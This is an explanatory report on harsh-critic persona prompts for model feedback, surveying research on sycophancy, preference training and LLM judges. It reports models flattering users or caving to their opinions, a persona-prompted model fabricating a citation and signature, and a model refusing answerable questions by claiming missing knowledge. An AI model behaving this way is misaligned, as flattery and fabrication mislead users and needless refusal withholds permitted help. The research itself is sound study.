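# Role-Play and Persona Prompting for Candid Model Feedback, and Its Limits

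## What is a critical persona prompt, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A critical persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model to answer as a harsh, sceptical or fault-finding character. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many people now ask them for feedback on essays, research papers, business plans, code and poems. By default, that feedback tends to be mild. Asking for a harsh character is the most popular remedy, partly because it takes only one sentence to write.

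Suppose a student has drafted this abstract: "Forty students on our course revised with flashcards. Their exam marks were six points higher than those of the rest of the class. Flashcards therefore improve exam marks." The student can paste it into a chatbot and ask, "What do you think of my abstract?" or write, "You are Reviewer 2, notorious for rejecting papers. Review this abstract." The draft has one serious fault. The forty students chose to use flashcards, and people who make that choice may work harder anyway, so the flashcards may not have caused the difference in marks. A user who sends the second request hopes to read that objection first, stated plainly, rather than in the fourth paragraph after compliments on the clear writing. Some users also want a verdict they can act on, and others want to rehearse for a real referee or audience.

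The London School of Economics (LSE) gives this reasoning in guidance for researchers from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It warns that generic prompts produce generic and sycophantic answers, and adds that "you usually do want it to be Reviewer 2", the peer reviewer researchers dread. LSE concedes that most of what such a character produces may be unhelpful or irrelevant, but argues that the rest can include points the author was too close to the work to notice. The University of Virginia similarly advises teachers who build their own chatbots that off-the-shelf models tend to flatter, so anyone who wants a challenging one has to write instructions for it.

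### The terms

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which yields a base model that can continue a document but is an unreliable assistant. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer.

A persona prompt is an instruction telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person or character. This report calls the persona critical when that character is harsh, sceptical or inclined to reject. The instruction can appear in an ordinary message or in the system prompt, which is text that a developer, or a user through a settings page, places before a conversation so that it applies to every reply. In either place, the instruction adds to the text from which the model predicts its reply, without retraining the model.

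An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to score work, or to accept or reject it. Much of the evidence on harsh feedback comes from LLM judges, because scores are far easier to compare than paragraphs of criticism.

### Common forms

The simplest critical persona prompt specifies only a temperament, as in "act as a brutally honest critic". The "Reviewer 2" persona comes from an academic joke about the second referee on a paper, who misses the point, demands new experiments and recommends rejection. Founders ask the model to play a hostile investor looking for a reason to pass. Some users name a real person known for bluntness, such as a television chef or a talent-show judge, assuming the training text included enough about that person for the model to imitate their manner.

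Longer versions describe a panel. LSE offers a sample prompt with four "highly critical academic reviewers". One is obsessed with methodological rigour, and the others focus on theory, practical impact and writing. Each reviewer must name at least two strengths and at least five faults, link every fault to a quotation or passage, and suggest fixes.

Besides assigning a character, that prompt requires each reviewer to find five faults, however good the paper is, and to give evidence for each. It also tells the reviewers not to hold back. If the review is harsher or more useful, any of these could be the reason. It is also hard to isolate the effect of a persona in the research. Some experimenters give the model a harsh character, while others change only the tone, the strictness of the standard, or what the user says about the work. Results from the second group are only indirect evidence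 about critical personas.

### Why default feedback is mild

The usual explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts or the work justify. The best-known early experiment on feedback is dated because it used assistants from 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) to comment on solutions to maths problems, on arguments and on poems. They then repeated each request with one added sentence, in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and picked the more positive one. None of the prompts gave the model a character to play.

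The comments became more positive when the user liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. Claude 2 even contradicted itself about a short argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours. It told a user who liked the argument that the argument was strong and its key premise was accurate. It told a user who disliked the argument that it "rests on a flawed premise", referring to the same premise.

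The premise is true. So the harsher of the two replies was also the worse one, and its main objection was a false alarm: an objection to something that is not in fact a fault. Anyone who expects candour from a negative cue should keep this case in mind, although a single exchange with a 2023 model cannot show how often it happens. The behaviour itself has not vanished. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes asking an AI tool about a poem, receiving praise, calling the poem trash, and then receiving agreement that it is trash. (Whether the mild answer hides a different opinion is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

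To find out why training would produce this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues examined the human judgements that post-training relies on. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

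A small lean can still grow during training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of post-training on preferences. It begins with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. From those comparisons the developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, chosen so that the gap between two scores accounts for how often people prefer one answer to the other:

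P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user's question contains a mistaken belief, and raters pick the answer that goes along with it over the answer that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing answer then earns a score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the last step, training shifts the model towards answers with high scores while a penalty keeps it from straying too far from where it started. In the idealised case the result has an exact form:

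new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose the model went along with the user's mistake in 30% of its replies before this step. With a 60–40 lean among raters, that share rises to 39% when β is 1 and to 59% when β is 3, so at the higher setting the model no longer corrects the user in most of its replies.

The formula also shows when training does not increase sycophancy. If the starting model never agrees with the user's mistake, there is no sycophancy to amplify. If raters score corrections higher, the same procedure makes the model less sycophantic. (Under strong optimization pressure, a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh the averages in either direction.) To measure how often agreement scores higher, Shapira and colleagues used a large set of prompts containing a user's wrong guess or a user's challenge to an earlier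 answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies with a system prompt telling the model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting replies with one telling it, "Your top priority is factual accuracy." Public reward models then scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the experimenters drew several replies and kept the one with the top score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Preference training therefore pushes towards agreement on a large minority of questions and away from it on the others.

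Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favour the reply that feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, and that some share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. A user who pastes in a draft and then rates the review thumbs-up or thumbs-down is in that position.

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, found that ChatGPT had become noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the company concluded that several changes, including the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened a reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term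 feedback".

Preference training may not be the whole explanation. The derivation concerns agreement with false beliefs, while a review of a draft mostly consists of praise and criticism. A model can disagree with a writer and still praise the draft too much. The closest direct evidence is also from 2023, when Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning and found that it increasingly tailored feedback to the user's attitude as training went on. Results for other kinds of sycophancy were mixed, and using the same preference model to choose among sampled answers reduced two of them.

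The second is that some of the behaviour begins before post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, from base models through the stages of post-training to release. They gave each one multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much of the right answer's lead over the wrong one that line removed. Every base model gave way to such claims to some extent, and gave more weight to a professor than to a source with a poor record. When the user objected to a correct answer, base models largely kept it, while every post-trained version gave it up more readily. The study didn't test requests for reviews, but if the result carries over to them, an opening such as "I wrote this and I think it's strong" triggers a tendency the model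 learned from ordinary text, while post-training added the tendency to give in when the author argues back.

### How mild, and on what

Excessive praise is harder to measure than a changed answer, because some praise is deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score how much praise each reply contains, estimate how much the user's contribution warranted, and measure the excess. The warranted amount depends on the quality of the contribution and on what one would expect from that user, so a five-year-old who gets a sum right deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. The experimenters varied the user's persona but did not change the model's.

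The rates depend heavily on the subject. The table shows the share of replies with excessive praise. It includes rates from the automatic measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and rates from human labels on a smaller set of replies for two models.

| Subject | Claude Sonnet 4.6, automatic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, human labels | GPT-5.4, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 41.9% | 29.6% | 49.6% |
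| Economics questions | 1.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Chemistry questions | 0.3% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

Human labelling and the automatic measure give different exact figures, but both show a large gap between the first row and the other two. Some disagreement is unavoidable because what counts as too much praise depends on norms. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies without training in the method matched the researchers' labels only moderately well.

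Unlike the economics and chemistry items, moral arguments have no answer key. Essays and business plans don't either, so feedback on drafts probably belongs nearer the top of the table, although none of the tasks involved reviewing a draft. The kind of praise also suggests this, since most of the surplus went to what the user had produced and tended to describe ordinary contributions as unusually insightful. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in the near-meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance".

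Vennemeyer and colleagues compared replies to a bare contribution with replies to the same contribution followed by "What do you think?", which is nearly the plain request made by the student with the flashcards. The added question raised the rate of excessive praise in all four models, from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B. Praise also barely tracked merit, and an author learns very little from a compliment that nearly every draft receives. For GPT-5.4, the warranted amount of praise rose about 200-fold from the tenth of cases that warranted least to the tenth that warranted most, while the amount it gave rose about fourfold.

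Informal tests by journalists confirm that the problem varies with the model and the task, but they are too small to show more. In November 2026 a TWiT presenter told GPT-6 three times each that it was wrong about the capital of Australia and about whether 51 is prime, and it kept its correct answers. But when asked which of two friends was more to blame for a quarrel, it gave a firm verdict, then weakened it to "only slightly" after the presenter pushed it twice without adding any facts about the quarrel. In Illingworth's 27 conversations about false climate claims, one of three chatbots gave in. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude*, which tested somewhat older models, reports that Gemini 3.0 responded to a boastful business pitch with comparisons to Steve Jobs and Henry Ford, while Claude Haiku 4.5 brought up how often start-ups fail. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone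 regardless* found users divided in September 2026 on whether ChatGPT had become less sycophantic.

Models also give mild feedback when there is no author in the conversation to please. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The prompt contained the conference's guidelines, and the researchers added no instruction to be lenient or harsh. They set aside one human reviewer's score as a noisy but independent measure of each paper's quality. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o gave almost every paper, including the weak ones, a 6 or a 7. Its scores were about 1.6 points higher than human reviewers' scores on papers written without detectable AI help, and about 2.2 points higher on papers with such help.

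Those reviews have two faults. The first is that GPT-4o's severity was too low, where severity means how low a reviewer's scores run overall, or how little evidence of a fault it needs before it objects. The second is that GPT-4o showed almost no discrimination, which is how well a reviewer's verdicts separate sound work from flawed work. A harsher instruction that took two points off every paper would bring the average down to roughly the human level, but good and bad papers would still get similar scores, now 4 and 5 instead of 6 and 7.

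GPT-4o was too strict when it had to accept or reject papers, although it had been too generous when it scored them. Sharma, Joachims and Dean also gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked for the final decision, the job of a senior reviewer at the conference. It accepted 44 of the papers, or 19%, whereas the conference had accepted 107. It was not assigned a harsh character in either task.

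## What does a persona change in a model's output, and what does it leave alone?

A critical persona prompt usually combines several instructions. The student with the flashcards abstract might write, "You are a ruthless professor of statistics who referees for a top journal. Don't spare my feelings. List five things wrong with this abstract." This prompt sets a tone, permits bluntness, raises the standard, requires faults and assigns the model expertise. Any of the five could change the review on its own.

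| Part | Wording in the student's prompt | What it could change by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "ruthless" | The wording of each objection |
| Permission | "Don't spare my feelings" | Whether the model mentions a fault it would otherwise leave out |
| Standard | "referees for a top journal" | How serious a fault has to be before it counts against the work |
| Demand for faults | "List five things wrong" | The number of objections |
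| Claimed expertise | "professor of statistics" | The vocabulary, the choice of topics and perhaps the accuracy |

A harsher tone turns "you might ask whether keener students chose the flashcards" into "this comparison is worthless", which makes the same objection but leaves out the reason. A higher standard could turn a request for revisions into a rejection even if the faults listed stay the same. Demanding five faults is riskier, because the abstract has only one serious fault. A reviewer can fairly add that forty students is a small group and that they all took one course, but may have to invent the other two faults.

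### Why one part cannot take the credit

Suppose the model gives the abstract 7 out of 10 with the plain request and 4 with the full prompt. The higher standard may account for all three points. Or the standard may lower the score by one point, the demand for faults by another, and their interaction by a third. Both explanations fit the scores. The prompt has five parts that can each be present or absent, which makes 32 possible prompts, and this comparison tests only two. To attribute a change in score to one part, an experimenter has to add or remove that part while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

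Changing the standard a model is told to apply can substantially change its verdicts, even without a persona. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models classify items as safe or unsafe under a written rubric, and varied how strict the rubric's threshold was. Moving from the strict to the lenient version flipped 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Nearly all the flips went from unsafe to safe, as the new wording required.

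Extra detail in a prompt can also make a judge stricter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 designs for LLM judges, none built around a harsh persona. The judges' leniency rate was 81.3% with the basic prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3% across all the designs. A persona description adds detail to a prompt, so part of a harsher score may come from that detail rather than from the character described.

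Experimenters often bundle the parts too. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, had six models grade 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5, first with a neutral prompt and then in the role of a strict judge. The average score fell from 3.35 to 2.73, while human graders had given 3.49. But the strict prompt did more than assign a role. It told the model to assume that the essay had flaws, to give 3 or less on any criterion without specific evidence of quality, and to consider a 1 or a 2 wherever it saw a major flaw. A cap of 3 lowers the average whatever temperament the judge is playing. On 700 news summaries the fall was smaller, from 3.94 to 3.67, and there the supposedly neutral prompt had already described the judge as "strict and consistent". (The strict role had no clear effect on how well the models ranked the texts, which is a matter of discrimination rather than severity.)

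Ordinary users run into the same difficulty. In a test published by Apolitical (2025), a website for public servants, the writer spliced fragments of meeting transcripts into nonsense and asked an AI tool for feedback three times. The tool praised the text highly when the request was plain. When told to be "very critical", it gave no praise and listed sensible faults, including incoherence and poor grammar. When told to be extremely harsh, it made much the same points in more brutal words.

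The second and third requests did more than ask for further criticism, so the test doesn't establish that asking for criticism uncovers faults and asking for more only sharpens the tone. The second also told the tool that the user thought the writing was bad, and Sharma and colleagues had found that such a remark by itself makes comments more negative. The third added that the user wouldn't mind, which gave the tool permission. None of the three assigned a character. The criticism was right in this case because the text really was nonsense, so the test doesn't show how the same requests would affect feedback on a good draft.

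### The Idaho test

A small test at the University of Idaho comes closer to isolating the character. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had four models label texts as positive, neutral or negative and explain their labels. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, then graded the explanations from a random sample of 400 observations on nine criteria, with a separate prompt for each. To grade coherence, the judge wrote a rationale and then chose one of five descriptions of how well the ideas flowed from one sentence to the next, ranging from no logical flow to excellent flow.

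The first scores were very high. Overton, who generally avoids role prompting, then added three lines to the judge's instructions. One told the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". Another, partway through, reminded it to respond as "a harsh critic". The last asked it to review its answers for harshness and fairness and change them if necessary. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores among the four models, out of 5, before and after the change.

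| Criterion | Original prompt | With the three harsh lines | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.84–4.89 | 3.63–4.50 | 0.65 |
| Plausibility | 4.03–4.14 | 3.75–3.87 | 0.26 |
| Fluency | 4.52–4.65 | 4.29–4.47 | 0.22 |
| Factuality | 4.72–4.81 | 4.54–4.69 | 0.16 |
| Informativeness | 3.72–3.95 | 3.56–3.88 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 4.38–4.51 | 4.27–4.41 | 0.10 |
| Restatement | 4.28–4.46 | 4.23–4.36 | 0.09 |
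| Entailment | 4.89–4.97 | 4.80–4.92 | 0.07 |
| Relevance | 5.00 | 4.99–5.00 | 0.00 |

The same three lines lowered the coherence score by two-thirds of a point but left relevance at 5. Relevance may not have changed because an explanation of a label is either about the text or not, and these explanations were. Coherence is more open to interpretation. The top score required every sentence to build "seamlessly" on the one before, while the next score down required clear links between most pairs of sentences, so a strict reader could give a decent paragraph the lower score without finding any new flaw in it. This is a guess, since Overton did not vary the scale.

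The models' order on coherence also changed. GPT-OSS fell from third place to last, with its score dropping from 4.86 to 3.63. The other three kept their relative order, with Command A falling from 4.89 to 4.50, Phi-4 from 4.87 to 4.41 and Gemma 3 from 4.84 to 4.31. GPT-OSS was also the judge, so it was scoring its own explanations. Overton had included these because judges tend to favour their own output, and was surprised to find the reverse. Overton acknowledges that it is unclear whether the result would hold in a larger sample or with another judge.

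Overton considers the harsh prompt an improvement because the scores spread out more. In a note on the piece, an editor goes further and says the judge distinguishes more sharply between good and mediocre work. There are two reasons to doubt that.

Most of the new separation between models comes from GPT-OSS's result on coherence. The gap between the top and bottom model on coherence grew from 0.05 to 0.87, but without GPT-OSS it would have grown only to 0.19. On each of the other eight criteria, the gap changed by less than 0.1.

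Second, scores bunched at the top of a scale will spread out if anything lowers them. Imagine 100 explanations that all score 5, and a judge that takes a point off 50 of them at random. The average drops to 4.5 and the scores now vary, but they don't show which explanations are better. Telling a discerning judge from a random one requires knowing which explanations deserved to lose a point, and no human had graded them. Overton's significance tests compare the harsh scores with the original ones, so they show that the prompt changed the scores, but not whether the new scores are more accurate.

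The only outside evidence counts somewhat against the harsh judge's scores. Overton chose Gemma 3 as an underperforming model on the original labelling task and GPT-OSS as a high-performing one, but the harsh judge scored GPT-OSS well below Gemma 3 on coherence. This evidence is weak, because a model can label texts well and explain itself badly.

Despite its mild scores, the original prompt already told the judge that its evaluations "should be very critical" and that it should not find fault where there was none. The harsh version kept both instructions and added a harsh character and a second look at the answer. The test therefore does not measure the difference between a harsh critic and a plain "What do you think?", and the second look alone might have lowered some scores.

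### When the judge has the answer key

Relevance barely changed in the Idaho study, and verdicts with a known right answer can be just as hard to change. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether another model had answered a maths, science or general reasoning question correctly. The judges could see the reference answer. They were assigned personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, and gave 64,824 verdicts for each combination of judge, persona and response length.

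The strict persona barely changed the better judges' accuracy when they gave a one-word verdict. Qwen3-14B went from 89.5% to 89.4%, and Phi-4 from 89.6% to 89.8%. The personas affected weaker models more. When Phi-4-mini could reason at length before its verdict, the strict persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. Laddha and colleagues think the persona led it to second-guess correct answers, and that longer reasoning gave the persona more text to influence. The lenient persona cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one-word verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because the model accepted wrong answers as reasonable attempts.

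A person who wants feedback on a draft has no reference answer to supply, so the stronger judges may not be as steady there. Even judgments of seemingly easy cases can change when the standard is a matter of policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changing the threshold flipped judgments of ambiguous items more often than clear ones, but it still flipped between 30% and 68% of the clear ones.

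### Does claimed expertise add knowledge?

Telling a model that it is a professor of statistics does not retrain it, so the role cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The role could still help the model use what it has learned, if the word "professor" makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that experts write. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published guidance that recommends such roles or gives examples of them.

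In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, under 162 roles ranging from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend. None of the roles produced significantly better accuracy than using no role. Picking the best role for each question after the fact would have raised accuracy a good deal, but the researchers' automatic methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than picking at random.

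*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, used stronger models and harder questions. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 65%. The second was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. The twelve conditions were a baseline, world-class experts in eight subjects, a layperson, a young child, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times in each condition because answers vary between attempts.

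On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline for any model, and matching the expert to the subject didn't help. The only significant improvement came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. One such result is not surprising among so many combinations of model and persona, and Basil and colleagues treat it as a quirk. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas brought no significant gain in five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with five expert personas, including a gain of 8.9 points with the engineer. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such benefit.

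Personas could harm performance more reliably than they improved it. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. When the experimenters assigned Gemini 2.5 Flash an expertise that did not match the question, it refused to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 attempts. It usually cited a lack of relevant knowledge, although the persona had not removed any.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results for expert personas. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks with objectively correct answers, and gave each persona only one attribute to isolate that attribute's effect. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona either helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. More specialised experts did better, but each step from "expert in history" towards something like "expert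 in Minoan civilization" added only about 0.8 of a percentage point.

Irrelevant details had larger effects. The same experimenters told the models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours, and compared the worst result in each group with the result for no persona:

robustness = min over irrelevant personas p of [accuracy with p − accuracy with no persona]

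Irrelevant persona details, such as names and colours, should not affect a model's accuracy, but in the worst case one lowered it by almost 30 percentage points. That figure comes from the most damaging detail on one of the most sensitive tasks, so a typical name lowers accuracy far less. Still, irrelevant details made a significant difference on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and larger models were no more robust. Telling models to disregard such details helped only the two largest, which have 70 billion parameters or more.

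Most critical personas include more detail than "expert in statistics". A user who asks for a famous television chef's opinion of a business plan also brings in a name, a nationality, a profession and a set of catchphrases, none of which is relevant to the plan. The results from Luz de Araujo and colleagues are a reason to leave such details out of the prompt, although they did not test characters like this or ask for reviews.

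Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a maths expert persona it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. Expert personas did improve scores for writing and for extracting information from a text, where format and tone matter more. However, another language model gave those scores, and the researchers suggest that a science persona helped by producing the kind of structure that model was likely to score highly.

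These studies disagree about whether an expert persona slightly improves accuracy, slightly reduces it or has no effect, and the answer seems to depend on the model and the task. None found a dependable gain. All used questions with known answers, and their accuracy results are for expert personas rather than critic personas.

### What a role does to an open-ended answer

Expert roles have more visible effects on longer, looser writing, such as a review of a draft, than on multiple-choice answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without an expert role. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer out of 5 without being told whether a role had been used. With the best method of choosing a role, expertise depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed, from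 4.05 to 4.01. The average over all six measures was almost unchanged, so reporting only the average would have hidden the gain in depth and the loss of clarity.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of a persona's benefits and costs in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and then asked for something substantial. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except for the role, and gave both the same one to three mechanical constraints, such as a ban on commas or a fixed number of sentences. Eight models answered and then continued the conversation with a simulated user for up to five turns.

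A large Qwen model was the main judge and applied the same checklist to both versions. Expert depth meant reasoning about priorities, trade-offs and exceptions instead of giving a generic explanation. Procedural fidelity meant delivering a complete, usable plan, table or piece of code. Avoiding fabrication meant not introducing unsupported statistics, citations or names, although the judge did not look up whether they were true. A program checked the mechanical constraints. The table shows the effect of adding the role, in percentage points, for five of the eight models. The other three were smaller Qwen models, whose results were broadly similar to the large one's.

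| Model | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Avoiding fabrication | Mechanical constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

Depth and procedure improved in seven of the eight models, though Llama's gain in depth was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in depth and got worse at procedure. The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. When Ji and colleagues had other models rescore 200 pairs of Qwen's answers, Claude Opus 4.8's scores showed a gain in depth of 0.05 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.35 in Qwen's own scores. Procedure improved in every judge's scores.

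Roles made the answers longer, and a longer answer has more room for both useful detail and unsupported claims. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the Qwen models, whose answers had grown most, adjusting for length. The gain in depth shrank from 0.97 to 0.36 and the gain in procedure from 0.69 to 0.21, but both remained clearly above zero. The loss in avoiding fabrication shrank from 0.06 to 0.009, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among pairs of similar length, the answers with a role did slightly better on this measure.

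So a role did not make these models fabricate more for a given amount of text. But it made their answers longer, so users still received more fabricated claims overall. One request for a medical case study is an extreme example. Without a role, the model declined to describe images that did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote a detailed case that earned full marks for depth and procedure, but included a journal reference and a named doctor's signature that had no basis in the request.

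Length does not explain the failures on mechanical constraints. With a persona, the odds of satisfying a constraint fell to about an eighth of what they had been, whether or not the analysis adjusted for length. One user wanted a search pattern for finding mentions of a "13th month salary" in German, and banned commas from the reply. The plain version returned only the pattern and passed. The "analyst" version failed because it added a professional explanation containing four commas, even though it noted that the pattern had none, as instructed. Compliance fell more for constraints on the body of the answer, such as required words and length, than for those on its outer layout, such as a title.

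The roles in this study were mostly professional, so it is indirect evidence about critical personas. If the result carries over, it matters for prompts like LSE's panel, which also requires a quotation or passage for every fault. A model playing a referee may leave these out, and without them the author cannot easily check whether a fault is in the draft.

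## Does a harsher reviewer tell good work from bad more accurately?

A critical persona lowers scores and raises more objections, but neither change shows that it tells good work from bad more accurately. For example, a reviewer might be given two versions of the flashcards abstract. In the student's version, forty students chose to use flashcards. In the other, a coin toss decided who used them, so keener students were no more likely to end up with the cards. A discerning reviewer would object to self-selection only in the student's version, while a merely severe one would object to it in both. An author who sees a single review can't tell which kind of reviewer wrote it.

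Testing whether a harsher reviewer is more accurate requires work whose quality is already known, which the Idaho test lacked. Researchers have rarely tested harsh personas against known answers, human grades or real decisions. None of those tests showed a dependable improvement in telling good work from bad, and in some the harsh persona did much worse.

### Two numbers instead of one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgments made under uncertainty, gives severity and discrimination a number each. Treat a flaw as the signal and an objection as a report that the signal is present. The hit rate H is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound drafts that it objects to. Then:

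d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. The example that follows also uses z(90%), which is 1.28, and z(10%), which is −1.28.

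The theory assumes that each draft shows some amount of evidence of a fault. Flawed drafts show more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for flawed and sound drafts overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 for a reviewer that objects to sound drafts as often as to flawed ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before objecting and negative when it needs little.

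Suppose three reviewers each read the same 100 drafts, of which 50 are flawed and 50 are sound.

| Reviewer | Objections to flawed drafts | Objections to sound drafts | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 70% |
| Harsh | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% |
| Discerning | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |

For the mild reviewer, H is 50% and F is 10%, so d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c is −½(0 − 1.28) = 0.64. For the harsh one, H is 90% and F is 50%, which gives the same d′ and a c of −0.64. The harsh reviewer has a lower threshold for objecting but is no better at telling flawed drafts from sound ones, so it catches 20 more flawed drafts than the mild one and also objects to 20 more sound ones.

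Counting only the flaws a reviewer catches favors the harsh reviewer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors and counting false alarms as well.

Counting only correct verdicts is not enough either, because the mild and harsh reviewers tie at 70%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-tie between two real models deciding whether a request called for an external tool. Gemma 2 9B had a balanced accuracy of 65% and Phi-3.5-mini had 64%. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, often wrongly. Accuracy alone doesn't show that Gemma needs a push towards calling the tool and Phi a push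 away from it.

### When most of the drafts are sound

The tie at 70% also depends on half the drafts being flawed. Suppose only 10 of the 100 are flawed, and the reviewers keep the same hit and false-alarm rates.

| Reviewer | Flawed drafts caught | Sound drafts objected to | Share of objections that are false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 64% | 86% |
| Harsh | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 83% | 54% |

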